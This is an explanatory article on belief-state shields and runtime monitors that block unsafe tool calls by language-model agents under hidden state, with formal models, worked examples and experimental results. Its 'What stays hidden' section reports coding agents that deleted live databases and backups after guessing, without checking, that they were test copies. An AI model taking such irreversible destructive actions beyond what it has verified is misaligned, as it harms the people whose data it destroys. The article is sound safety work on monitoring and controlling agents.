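# Belief-State Shields for Tool-Using Language Model Agents

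## What is a shield, and what can a tool-using agent not see?

A shield is a program that stands between an agent and its environment and stops actions that could lead to harm. The idea comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves things about programs and machines. Researchers have applied it to hardware designs, computer games and, more recently, robots and self-driving cars. A tool-using agent is a language model that acts by calling programs, such as a database client, an email sender or a command shell, and reads their output. Such an agent can delete a table or move money, so it is an obvious candidate for a shield. But neither the agent nor the shield can see everything that makes an action safe or unsafe. A belief-state shield tries to account for this by using a belief, which assigns a probability to each condition the environment might be in.

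### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program, called the scaffold, and tell the model each tool's name, what it does and which arguments it takes. The model reads the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes a tool call, such as a database command containing the name of a table. The scaffold picks the call out of the text, runs the tool and adds the output to the record as text. The model then reads the updated record and writes its next call. This continues until the model writes a final answer instead.

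*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) usefully treats tools as part of the environment, and the agent gets no information beyond the tool descriptions and whatever the tools return. The database and the client program that connects to it are therefore both outside the agent. The model receives only the text that the client prints from them.

A monitor is a program that watches an agent's actions and observations at runtime and judges their safety. A shield is a monitor that can also block or replace an action before it takes effect. (Papers on language models also use the words gate, guardrail and enforcer.) The natural place for a shield is between the agent writing a tool call and the scaffold running it. Until the scaffold runs the call, a command to delete a table is only a string and can be discarded harmlessly. Afterwards it may be too late, and a monitor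 that can only watch may well raise the alarm after the table is gone. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) stress that an agent's plan can have irreversible effects, such as an unauthorised payment. Monitors for language model agents already exist, and Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents.

A shield protects only against calls that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the database can bypass it. Unless someone gives the shield extra access, it reads only the same calls and outputs as the model, so it has no more information than the agent it guards.

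### Where shields come from

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a program that watches another program's steps and terminates it just before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that some bad thing never happens, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) took up the problem for hardware. Because hardware cannot simply halt, its shields correct wrong outputs immediately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; appeared at AAAI 2018) then put shields around agents that learn by trial and error from rewards.

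Preventing harm is easy if a shield can block every call, but the agent is then useless. Schneider points out that a stricter rule also enforces any looser one, and that the strictest rule permits no execution at all. Bloem and colleagues therefore also ask for minimum interference, meaning that the shield should change the system's behaviour only where it must. Their example is a traffic light controller at a crossing, where both roads must never have green together and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Keeping every light red would satisfy both rules, but they want a shield that corrects only the controller's forbidden outputs.

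A shield also has to look ahead, so a list of forbidden commands is not enough. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second, the outflow can drop to zero, and the valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The tank still has room then, but the valve might not close in time to prevent an overflow.

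To predict this, the shield needs a model of the tank. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) state in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that every guarantee is relative to the model, so if the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

### Blocking a call, or offering only safe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues tried the shield in two positions. In preemptive shielding, the shield works out which actions are safe, and the agent chooses from those. In post-posed shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the chosen action with a safe one if it is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding.

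A shield that offers a list of safe actions lets the agent pick the best one. But the agent must be able to take the list as input, which not every learning algorithm allows. A shield that overwrites unsafe choices is easier to add. It works on an agent that has finished learning, and Alshiekh and colleagues note that the agent need not know about the shield. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one, which stays closer to what the agent was trying to do.

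The second arrangement seems to suit a language model better. A simulated robot on a grid has four moves, so a shield can list the safe ones. But a language model writes commands with arbitrary arguments, and nobody can list all the safe commands. The nearest equivalent is to remove a whole tool, such as a deletion tool, from the descriptions the model reads, which is crude because some tasks require deletion.

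It is hard to choose a safe command to substitute for "delete this table", whereas a drone about to hit a wall can turn left. The simplest answer is to refuse the call and return a message in place of the tool's output. The hardware shield of Bloem and colleagues must act without delay and cannot insert extra steps. A database deletion can usually wait, so a shield can hold it back while the agent gathers more information.

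### States, actions and observations

The standard model for computing shields is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* describes everything about the environment that affects what happens next. An *action* is something the agent can do. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone flying between buildings in a southwest wind. If the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the next cell with probability p, and the wind carries it into a building with probability 1 − p.

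Alshiekh and colleagues write an MDP as a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R), with slightly different letters:

- S is a finite set of states, and s₀ is the state at the start.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward for each step.

A shield has no use for R. What it needs in its place is a statement of which outcomes count as harm.

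In an MDP the agent reads the state directly. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic, and the usual remedy is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment still has a state and still moves at random, but the state is now hidden. After each action the agent receives an *observation*, which depends on the state and may be incomplete or wrong. As a tuple, without the reward, this is (S, A, P, Ω, O, b₀):

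- S, A and P are as before.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O(o | a, s′) is the probability of observing o when action a has just led to state s′.
- b₀ gives the probability of each state at the start.

Some papers let the observation depend only on the new state. For tools, it is more natural to let it depend on the action too, since the output depends heavily on which tool the agent called. If every observation reveals the true state, the POMDP reduces to an ordinary MDP.

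Language model researchers have widely adopted this description. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) treat things such as database contents and user preferences as states, and tool output and the user's messages as observations. The agent never observes the state itself. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes an agent in a company's digital workspace that updates a customer record and gets back a success message or an error. The hidden state may include millions of files, along with service configurations and system logs.

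Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield's model can leave out every feature that has no bearing on safety, so it doesn't need transition probabilities for millions of files, which would be impractical to write down. Deciding whether an agent may delete a table, for example, may require very few features, though someone still has to choose them correctly.

### What stays hidden

An agent often cannot directly observe whether a system is live or a test copy. In April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment (the test copy) of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. It ran into an obstacle and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's hosting provider. Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* that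 this one call also deleted the live database and the backups.

When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence about the cause. But the firm's founder, Jeremy Crane, also said that staging and the live system shared the volume, the sort of fact that determines whether a deletion is safe. The firm eventually got its data back, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. A Russian news report, Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a case three months later in which Claude Opus 5 mistook another firm or developer's live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

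An agent may also be unable to tell whether a write succeeded. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with imperfect tools, treats the health of every service and how every tool actually works as hidden state. One of its tests injects an error, such as a timeout, after the model's first call. Outside a benchmark, when a payment times out, the money may or may not have moved, and retrying is right only if it hasn't. A success message can also mislead. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), which models agents that recover from failures, allows for tool feedback that is random or incomplete.

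An agent may also be unaware that a record has changed since the agent read it. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents work on a company's customer records, which can change during a task. The agents see these records only through tool results, which show the data as it was when the tool was called. If a colleague edits a record a minute later, the text in the agent's history stays the same.

Authorisation differs from the other cases because the missing fact may be something only a person knows. *CoVe* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, splits the hidden state into the condition of the environment and the intent of the user. A database query cannot settle what the user meant, but the agent can ask, and the formal model treats a question to the user as an action that produces an observation. The answer can also change, as in *MAGMA-GEN*, where a new instruction can revise the hidden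 task partway through.

Older enforcement work could often avoid the problem of hidden state by choosing rules about visible events. Schneider's standard example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, which a monitor can enforce by watching the program's own steps. With a rule like "never delete a live table that has no backup", the monitor can see the deletion, but whether the table is live and whether a backup exists are facts about the environment that the log of calls may not show.

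### A table to delete

A small model of a PocketOS-style accident makes the problem exact. The numbers are arbitrary. An agent must delete a table, and the hidden state is one of three:

- T: the table is in a test copy, which is always restorable.
- L: the table is live and has no backup.
- B: the table is live and has a backup.

At the start, T has probability 0.7, L has 0.3, and B has 0. The only way to reach B is to make a backup. The agent has four tools.

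| Tool | In T | In L | In B |
|---|---|---|---|
| look | returns the label "test" 9 times in 10, otherwise "live" | returns "live" 9 times in 10, otherwise "test" | returns "live" 9 times in 10, otherwise "test" |
| backup | changes nothing, returns "ok" | turns L into B with probability 0.9, returns "ok" even when it fails | changes nothing, returns "ok" |
| verify | returns "good" | returns "missing" | returns "good" |
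| delete | harmless | destroys data | harmless |

Looking and verifying don't change the state. The result of "verify" is always right, but it shows only whether the data could be restored, so "good" can mean either a test copy or a live table with a backup. This difference doesn't matter for safety, since deleting is harmless in both cases.

Suppose the agent's first call is "delete". If the state is T, stopping the call is a false block, which means blocking a safe action. If the state is L, letting the call through destroys the data. The shield receives the same call in both states. Now suppose the agent runs "backup" first, gets "ok", and then calls "delete". The state may still be L, because the failed backup also returned "ok".

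## How does a monitor keep track of what it cannot see?

After "backup" returns "ok", a shield cannot tell whether the table is in L or B, but it can work out how likely each state is. It starts from the probabilities in b₀ and revises them after every tool call. The result is its belief. (A language model can also write down its own guess about the hidden facts, but here a program calculates the belief from a model of the environment.)

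### Updating a belief

Suppose the current belief is b, the agent takes action a, and observation o comes back. The monitor first predicts where the action may have taken the environment:

p(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over all states s

It then corrects this prediction by giving more weight to the states that were likely to produce o:

b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · p(s′) / N

Here N is the total probability of observing o, the sum of O(o | a, s′) · p(s′) over all states s′. Dividing by N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) contains a single formula for both steps.

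In the table example, the monitor starts with a probability of 0.7 for T and 0.3 for L. The agent calls "look" and gets "test". Looking doesn't change the state, so the predicted probabilities are the same as the old ones. The label "test" has probability 0.9 in T and 0.1 in L, and multiplying these by the predicted probabilities gives weights of 0.63 and 0.03. Dividing by their sum, 0.66, lowers the probability of L to about 0.045.

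Next the agent calls "backup" and gets "ok". The prediction moves nine tenths of L's probability to B, which leaves about 0.45% in L. The correction has no effect, because "backup" returns "ok" in every state. Finally, "verify" returns "good", which is impossible in L.

| Call and output | T | L | B | Belief support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 70% | 30% | 0 | {T, L} |
| look, "test" | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0 | {T, L} |
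| backup, "ok" | 95.5% | 0.45% | 4.1% | {T, L, B} |
| verify, "good" | 95.9% | 0 | 4.1% | {T, B} |

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that remembering only the most probable state is not enough in general, because an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account. After the first "look", the most probable state is T, in which deleting is harmless. A monitor that stored only "T" would allow the deletion, which would destroy data about one time in 22.

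The monitor needs to store only the full belief. If the model is right, the complete log of calls and outputs contains no further information about the current state. This is useful when an agent's log runs to thousands of lines.

The model can easily be wrong, though. A second "look" that also returned "test" would cut L from 4.5% to about 0.5%, but only if errors in the two labels are independent. If the label comes from a configuration file that somebody filled in wrongly, every "look" will return the same wrong answer. The hidden state would then have to include whether the file is correct. More observations also can't help a belief assign probability to a possibility the model leaves out, such as the shared storage volume at PocketOS.

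Beliefs can also become less certain over time. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes a robot in a circular corridor with three identical doors. Its door sensor is right nine times in ten, and its moves vary in length. After seeing a door on two moves in a row, the robot has a fairly good idea of where it is. When it moves again and sees only corridor, its belief spreads out. Similarly, if colleagues can edit a customer record and the transition model includes their edits, each step after the agent reads the record shifts some probability towards "changed".

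### Keeping only what is possible

Often nobody knows that a backup fails one time in ten, only that it can fail. In that case a monitor can track the belief support, the set of states that still have a probability above zero. If the current support is U, the next one is:

U′ = { s′ : O(o | a, s′) > 0, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in U }

The monitor follows every possible transition and discards the states that could not have produced the observation. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that this requires knowing only which transitions and observations can occur (the graph of the POMDP).

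The support in the example starts as {T, L}. "Look" can return either label in either state, so calling it never changes the support. A "backup" that returns "ok" adds B, which gives {T, L, B}. L stays because the backup may have failed. More backups don't remove L, though each one divides its probability by ten. Only "verify" shows whether the state is L. If it returns "good", the support becomes {T, B}, and if it returns "missing", the support becomes {L}.

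The support is therefore the same whether the chance of disaster is 30% or 0.0045%. A shield that blocks deletion whenever L is in the support doesn't use an estimate of the backup's failure rate, so a bad estimate can't cause it to make a mistake. But its decision also doesn't change after a hundred labels that all read "test".

### When nobody can give a probability

Some parts of an environment behave randomly with known probabilities, while others depend on choices whose probabilities are unknown. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of a plane landing while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The plane's vision system reports the vehicle's position with known error rates. But there is too little data to estimate how likely the driver is to wait or cross, so the model assigns no probabilities to the driver's decision.

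They call a sequence of observations a trace, written τ. Each state s has a state risk r(s), such as the probability of a crash within a given number of steps. A scheduler σ is a rule that settles every open choice. For a fixed scheduler, the monitor can work out how likely each path π through the model is, given the trace, and average the risk of the states where the paths end. The risk of the trace is the worst such average over all schedulers:

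R(τ) = max over σ of Σ Pr(π | τ, σ) · r(last state of π), summed over all paths π

When there are no open choices, there is nothing to maximise, so the trace risk is the expected risk under the current belief. Van der Maas and Junges (2025) give a small example of this kind in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*. A car is on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and its sensor shows "icy" both on ice and off the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car has left the road is 1/10. After "dry, icy, icy", it is 13/22, or about 59%.

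For the table, let r be 1 in L and 0 in T and B, so that the trace risk is the probability that deleting now would destroy data. After "test" and "ok" it is 0.45%. Now add a clean-up job that may remove the new backup at any time, and suppose nobody knows how often it runs. The risk is still 0.45% if the job doesn't run, but it is 4.5% if the job runs straight after the backup, because all the probability on B moves back to L. The trace risk is the larger of the two. Even "verify" now gives only temporary assurance, because the job may run after the check.

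### Why tracking can become expensive

When there are only open choices and no probabilities, the monitor tracks the set of states the system could be in, and the trace risk is the highest risk of any state in that set. Junges and colleagues show that processing each new observation takes time proportional to the number of transitions. When there are only probabilities, the monitor tracks a single belief, which needs one number per state. Both methods require little computation.

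With both together, the monitor has to track a set of beliefs. The clean-up job has already turned one belief into two. In general, the open choice can turn out differently in each hidden state, so a single update can produce up to one new belief for each combination of choices. Many of these are redundant, because a belief that is a weighted average of others can't have a higher expected risk than all of them. The monitor can drop such beliefs and keep only the corners of the set.

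The number of corners can be exponential in the number of states. Junges and colleagues construct a model with 2n + 1 states, in which n pairs of states each hold 1/n of the probability. In every pair, the open choices can put that share in either the "high" or the "low" state. This gives 2ⁿ different beliefs, all of them corners, so a model with 61 states has more than a billion. The monitor can't safely discard any of them, even if it knows the state risks, because each belief is the riskiest under some continuation of the trace.

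Rounding small probabilities down to zero doesn't work either. Suppose a monitor rounds L down to zero when it reaches 0.45%, and "verify" then returns "missing". The rounded belief gives that output a probability of zero, so the update divides zero by zero. Without the rounding, L would have risen to 100%. Junges and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that the error such pruning causes in the trace risk has no upper limit.

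### Checking one trace at a time

Their second algorithm uses the trace seen so far to build a new model, instead of tracking beliefs. In this model, the trace risk is an ordinary probability of reaching a certain state, which a program called a model checker can compute.

1. Split any state that can give several observations into copies with one observation each.
2. Unroll the model, which means making a separate copy of every state for each step of the trace.
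3. Add two end states, "harm" and "no harm". From each state s in the last step, go to "harm" with probability r(s) and otherwise to "no harm", after scaling r to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Wherever a path disagrees with the trace, send it back to the start.

The last step replaces Bayes' rule. It works like rerunning a simulation until a run matches what the monitor saw. For the table after a single "look" that returned "test", each run has a 0.03 probability of matching and ending in L, and a 0.63 probability of matching and ending in T. With the remaining probability of 0.34, the run returns "live" and the simulation starts over. The probability of eventually ending in L is 0.03/(1 − 0.34), which is the same 4.5% as before.

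The trace risk is the highest probability of reaching "harm" over all schedulers, and linear programming finds it in polynomial time. This avoids the exponential blow-up because the trace and the state risks are already fixed, so the solver can choose the worst option for each state and step without listing every combination. Belief tracking, by contrast, must keep anything that might matter after some future observation. However, the unrolled model grows with every observation, and the monitor has to solve it again each time.

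Junges and colleagues tested both algorithms on 50 random traces per model, using one core of a laptop. A trace failed if the monitor took more than a second to process any observation. In the Refuel model, a robot may run out of battery between charging stations. In the Evade models, two robots must not collide. The table gives results for traces of 500 observations, with the average total time for the traces that finished.

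| Model | States | Belief tracking: finished | Seconds | Unrolling: finished | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport-A | 20,910 | 50 | 3.7 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Airport-B (small) | 20,232 | 0 | – | 50 | 11.9 |
| Airport-B (large) | 41,820 | 0 | – | 11 | 21.3 |
| Refuel-B | 90,145 | 50 | 16.5 | 46 | 19.5 |
| Evade-I | 377,101 | 50 | 5.1 | 45 | 22.4 |
| Evade-V | 2,161 | 1 | 4.3 | 49 | 4.9 |

The number of states does not predict difficulty well. Belief tracking finished every trace on the largest model but only one on the smallest. Difficulty depends more on how many states remain possible at once and how much the open choices affect the belief. In Evade-I, the monitor can observe everything except the other robot's intended direction. In Evade-V, it cannot observe the other robot at all when that robot is out of range. The unrolling figures come from an exact solver. A faster approximate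 solver finished all 50 traces on the large Airport-B model in 0.9 seconds on average, but only 35 on Evade-V.

Sending paths back to the start turned out to be a weakness, because the resulting loops are hard for numerical solvers. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, found that this method gave wrong answers on 171 of 318 benchmarks when run with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Their replacement has no loops. To decide whether the trace risk exceeds a threshold λ, it asks whether any scheduler can make this quantity positive:

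Pr(harm and trace) − λ · Pr(trace)

With λ at 1%, the table example gives 0.03 − 0.0066 after "test", which is positive, so the risk is too high. After the backup it gives 0.003 − 0.0066, which is negative. For an unrolled model, the calculation takes time proportional to the model's size. Češka and colleagues reran the monitoring experiments on traces of 250 observations. The average time per trace on an Airport-B model fell from 21.7 seconds to 0.42, though better preprocessing alone had brought it down to 6.7. At 0.42 seconds per trace, each observation takes under two milliseconds, which is negligible for an agent that waits for a language model to write each call. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) extends the unrolling approach to models learned from data, with ranges in place of exact probabilities.

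If there are no open choices, the monitor may not need to calculate anything while the agent runs. Van der Maas and Junges compile the model in advance into a small automaton that reads observations and raises alarms. For the icy road, an automaton that raises an alarm after two "icy" readings in a row is correct for a threshold of 25% and traces of up to three readings. Proving such a monitor correct is coNP-hard, so no method can do it in polynomial time for every model unless P equals NP. Still, their prototype produced monitors that are provably correct on 10²² traces.

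### What tracking leaves out

A belief describes the current situation, given what has happened. Carr and colleagues write that state estimators, the programs that track beliefs or supports, "only reason about history and not about the future". In their experiments, learning agents that had an estimator but no shield still made unsafe choices.

The state risk r accounts for future outcomes, but in the airport model it is the chance of a crash if the plane's existing controller stays in charge. It doesn't show whether different actions would avoid the crash.

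If the agent in the table example loses its "verify" tool, its belief after "look" and "backup" is still the same, with L at 0.45% and a support of {T, L, B}. But it can no longer keep making backups and checking them until the answer is "good", then delete the table without risk. No sequence of the remaining calls removes L from the support, so the agent can never be sure that deleting is safe. In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) treat as a separate problem whether, from a given belief, any way of choosing actions reaches the goal and never enters a bad state.

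## How is a shield computed when the state is hidden, and does it work?

Carr and colleagues (AAAI 2023) built shields that track the belief support and block any action that could leave the agent without a safe way to continue. In six small simulated worlds, learning agents with these shields never broke a safety rule. Later tests with noisier observations went much worse.

The shields enforce either an avoid specification, which requires the agent never to reach certain bad states, or a reach-avoid specification, which also requires it to reach a goal with probability one. A belief is winning if some strategy meets the specification from that belief, and a winning region is a set of winning beliefs.

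### Why the probabilities drop out

An avoid specification is met only if the probability of reaching a bad state is zero. That probability is a sum over all paths to a bad state, and each path contributes the product of its step probabilities. The sum is therefore zero only if every path contains a step with probability zero. Replacing one positive probability with another can change a positive sum but can't make it zero.

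The goal condition requires a probability of one, but it depends on the same facts. Suppose the agent always has some path to the goal, whatever happens. In a finite model, there is then a smallest chance, say one in a thousand, of completing such a path within a fixed number of steps. If the agent keeps trying, the probability that it fails k times in a row is at most 0.999ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. A smaller chance makes the wait longer, but the probability of eventually reaching the goal is still one.

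So two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both losing. This theorem, which Carr and colleagues take from Junges and colleagues, makes the problem finite. The table example has infinitely many beliefs about T, L and B, but only seven supports.

Junges and colleagues also prove that every subset of a winning support is winning, so ruling out a state never turns a winning support into a losing one. Combining two winning supports, however, can produce a losing one. Suppose an agent has started a data migration that will corrupt a database unless it now stops the right one of two servers. The agent can finish safely if it knows which server to stop, but no strategy is safe if it doesn't know and has no way to find out.

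A shield therefore has to look ahead over supports and account for what the agent will not know later. It is not enough to work out the safe actions for each state separately and allow those that are safe in all of them. Before the migration begins, starting it counts as safe in both states, because in each one the agent could go on to stop the right server. A shield computed this way would allow the migration to start, and the agent would then be stuck because it would not know which server to stop.

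### From a winning region to a shield

Write W for the winning region and Next(U, a) for the supports that can follow when the agent takes action a at support U. There is one such support for each observation that might come back. The shield is a function ν from supports to sets of allowed actions:

ν(U) = { a : every support in Next(U, a) is in W }

An action passes only if the agent will still be in the winning region after every possible observation. One unlucky observation that leads outside is enough for a block. (The definition in Carr and colleagues also permits a shield that allows fewer actions than this.)

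At runtime, the shield only updates the support U after each observation, looks up ν(U) and checks the agent's proposed action against it. A program does all the lookahead beforehand, when it computes W.

*Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) proves that a shield of this kind blocks no more than it must, provided that W contains every winning support. Any action outside ν(U) could lead to a support from which no strategy is certain to reach the goal, so a strategy that takes such an action, even occasionally, loses its guarantee. The paper also proves that every winning support has at least one allowed action. The problem it studies has a goal but no separate list of bad states, although a bad state that the agent can never leave has the same effect.

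This is a version of the minimum interference that designers of hardware shields asked for, though it doesn't prevent false blocks.

### Computing the winning region

For an avoid specification, the computation starts with too many supports and removes the ones that turn out to be unsafe.

1. List every support that contains no bad state.
2. Remove each support at which every action could lead to a support that is no longer on the list.
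3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

In symbols, W₀ is the list from step 1, and each round computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = { U in Wᵢ : some action a has all of Next(U, a) in Wᵢ }

The rounds must end because there are finitely many supports. In the migration example, the first round removes the support in which the migration is running and either server could be the right one to stop. The shield then blocks starting the migration without knowing which server to stop, because doing so leads to the removed support. In larger models, the removals work backwards from the harm in the same way, often over many rounds.

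A reach-avoid specification needs one more kind of removal. A support is bad if any state in it is bad, but it is a goal only if every state in it is a goal state. After step 3, the program removes every support from which no sequence of allowed actions and possible observations leads to a goal support. This can leave another support with no safe action, so the program goes back to step 2. It stops when neither kind of removal changes the list.

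The extra work is worthwhile because a shield with only an avoid specification can block every action. An agent that does nothing destroys no data, so a shield that blocks everything still satisfies the specification. Step 2 helps because every support that survives has at least one allowed action. But the starting support may not survive, and then the shield allows no actions from the start. Even if it does survive, the allowed actions may be useless. Carr and colleagues used reach-avoid shields in their experiments for this reason.

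A model with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so listing them all is practical only for small models. Carr and colleagues used a faster method from Junges and colleagues, which uses a logic solver to build up a winning region and may stop before finding every winning support.

### The table, with a reliable check

The computation on the table example needs two more states for what happens after a deletion. In "done", the goal state, the table is gone and nobody has lost data. In "lost", the bad state, the data is gone too. Deleting leads from T or B to "done" and from L to "lost", and the tool prints the same message either way.

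"Look" never changes the support, so the table below leaves it out.

| Support | After "backup" | After "verify" returns "good" | After "verify" returns "missing" | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {T} | {T} | {T} | impossible | allowed |
| {B} | {B} | {B} | impossible | allowed |
| {T, B} | {T, B} | {T, B} | impossible | allowed |
| {L} | {L, B} | impossible | {L} | blocked |
| {T, L} | {T, L, B} | {T} | {L} | blocked |
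| {L, B} | {L, B} | {B} | {L} | blocked |
| {T, L, B} | {T, L, B} | {T, B} | {L} | blocked |

The avoid steps remove none of the seven supports, because looking is harmless in all of them. The shield blocks deletion whenever the support contains L, because deleting could then lead to "lost". To reach the goal, the agent can delete at once from {T}, {B} and {T, B}. From the other four supports, it can reach one of those three by backing up, verifying or both. The program therefore removes nothing, and all seven supports are winning.

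The agent starts at {T, L}. From there, it can safely delete the table if it first checks and backs up until "verify" returns "good". If the table starts in L, this takes about 1.1 backups on average. The shield blocks the deletion until the agent has done something that removes L from the support, but it doesn't require this particular method.

### The same table without it

If the agent cannot use "verify", the only supports it can reach without deleting are {T, L} and {T, L, B}. Both contain L, so the shield permanently blocks deletion.

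With only an avoid specification, both supports stay in the winning region, and the agent may look and back up any number of times. With a reach-avoid specification, the program removes both supports because neither has an allowed path to the goal. {T}, {B} and {T, B} are still in the winning region, but the agent can't reach them from its starting point.

A safe course therefore exists only because one tool, "verify", never wrongly returns "good". If it did so even once in a million times, L would remain possible after every check and the shield would never allow the deletion.

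Errors in the other direction do less damage. If "verify" sometimes returned "missing" for data that was restorable, the agent could call it again, and a "good" would still rule out L. The agent needs either an answer that never appears in the dangerous state or an action with a guaranteed effect. For example, if backups never failed, a single backup call would turn {T, L} into {T, B}.

Whoever sets up the shield can check whether the starting support is winning before the agent makes any calls, because the computation needs only the model of the environment. If the starting support is not winning, a more capable agent won't help. The agent needs another tool, or someone has to relax the specification and accept some risk.

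### What the model has to get right

Carr and colleagues call a model without exact probabilities a partial model, and they prove how accurate it has to be for each specification.

For a reach-avoid specification, the partial model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible in reality:

P′(s′ | s, a) > 0 if and only if P(s′ | s, a) > 0

Here P is the real environment and P′ is the model. For an avoid specification, the model must contain at least all the real transitions, and it may contain others:

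if P(s′ | s, a) > 0, then P′(s′ | s, a) > 0

(One sentence in the paper states this second condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition and the theorem give it as above.)

Leaving a real transition out of the model is dangerous under either specification. If the model omits failed backups, then after a backup returns "ok", the shield computes the support as {T, B} and allows a deletion that may destroy live data. A shield whose model left out the shared storage volume at PocketOS could have approved the deletion there for the same reason.

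If the model includes a transition that can't actually happen, the error can't cause harm, but it can make the goal appear reachable when it isn't. Suppose the server has run out of disk space and every backup fails, but the model still includes successful backups. The computation then finds a path from {L} to the goal, and the shield lets the agent keep trying to back up and verify forever. The agent loses no data, so the avoid specification holds, but it never finishes the task.

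This is a reason to add a transition whenever there is doubt, at least for an avoid specification, although each added transition can enlarge the supports and cause more false blocks. For example, a model in which any action could lead to any state satisfies the second condition, but its shield blocks every action.

Both theorems also assume that the model and the environment share the same states and observations. If "verify" can return "good" in L but the model omits this possibility, the shield drops L from the support by mistake. The guarantee for a database agent would therefore require someone to know every way its tools can behave, which is still a lot to know, though less than knowing all the probabilities.

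### Why the agent has to cooperate

A reach-avoid shield keeps the goal reachable but doesn't make the agent reach it. For example, when "verify" is available, an agent can stay in the winning region by calling "look" forever and never delete the table.

Carr and colleagues therefore require the agent to be fair, meaning that if it returns to the same situation infinitely often, it takes every allowed action there infinitely often. An agent that always gives each allowed action some positive probability is fair, and most learning agents explore in roughly this way. A fair agent that obeys the shield reaches the goal with probability one. An avoid specification doesn't need fairness, because delay doesn't violate it.

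A guarantee of reaching the goal with probability one doesn't limit the number of steps it takes. Chatterjee and colleagues construct an extreme case. In a version with three loops, a machine runs one loop of 2, 3 or 5 steps, and every step looks the same from outside. The agent may press a button only on the last step of the loop. Since it can't tell which loop is running, it has to wait for step 30, when all three would be on their last step. But the machine restarts with probability one half after every step, including the button press, so only about one attempt in a billion succeeds. No other safe strategy does better. As the number of loops grows, the expected time to reach the goal grows double-exponentially with the size of the model.

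Fairness is a doubtful assumption for a language model. A model that samples its output has some chance of trying a different call, but if it keeps repeating the same one, that chance may be too small to matter in practice.

### Six small worlds

Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six tasks in which an agent moves around a grid and cannot see everything.

| Task | What the agent must do | What it cannot see | States | Time to compute the shield |
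|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | leave a maze without stepping on a trap | its own position | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | its exact position and battery level | 270 | 6 s |
| Rocks | deliver a valuable rock and leave dangerous ones alone | which rocks are dangerous | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | reach a door before a faster robot catches it | the robot, beyond a short range | 4,232 | 142 s |
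| Intercept | catch a robot before it leaves the grid | the robot, outside a short range and a central corridor | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | reach the far corner past patrolling robots | the robots' exact positions | 5,976 | 167 s |

Two of the tasks have an action similar to "verify". In Evade the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving, and in Rocks it can test a rock from an adjacent cell and learn for certain whether it is dangerous. In one run of Evade, the shield blocked the moves south and east because the robot might have been nearby, and the agent scanned instead.

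Carr and colleagues trained small neural network agents from scratch with five standard learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, a version of SAC with a memory component, and REINFORCE. Most of the reported results come from REINFORCE, which plays a whole episode and then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The REINFORCE agent's network had one hidden layer of 100 units and trained for 5,000 episodes. The shield masked disallowed actions, so the agent chose only from the allowed ones.

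They ran the agents with and without a shield, and gave them either the raw observation or the belief support from the state estimator as input. This lets them separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of having some actions blocked.

### Violations

An episode could contain at most one violation of the safety rule. Averaged over the six tasks, REINFORCE without a shield violated the rule in 3,153 of its 5,000 training episodes, or about 63%, and another 1,023 times after learning. With the shield, there were no violations during or after learning.

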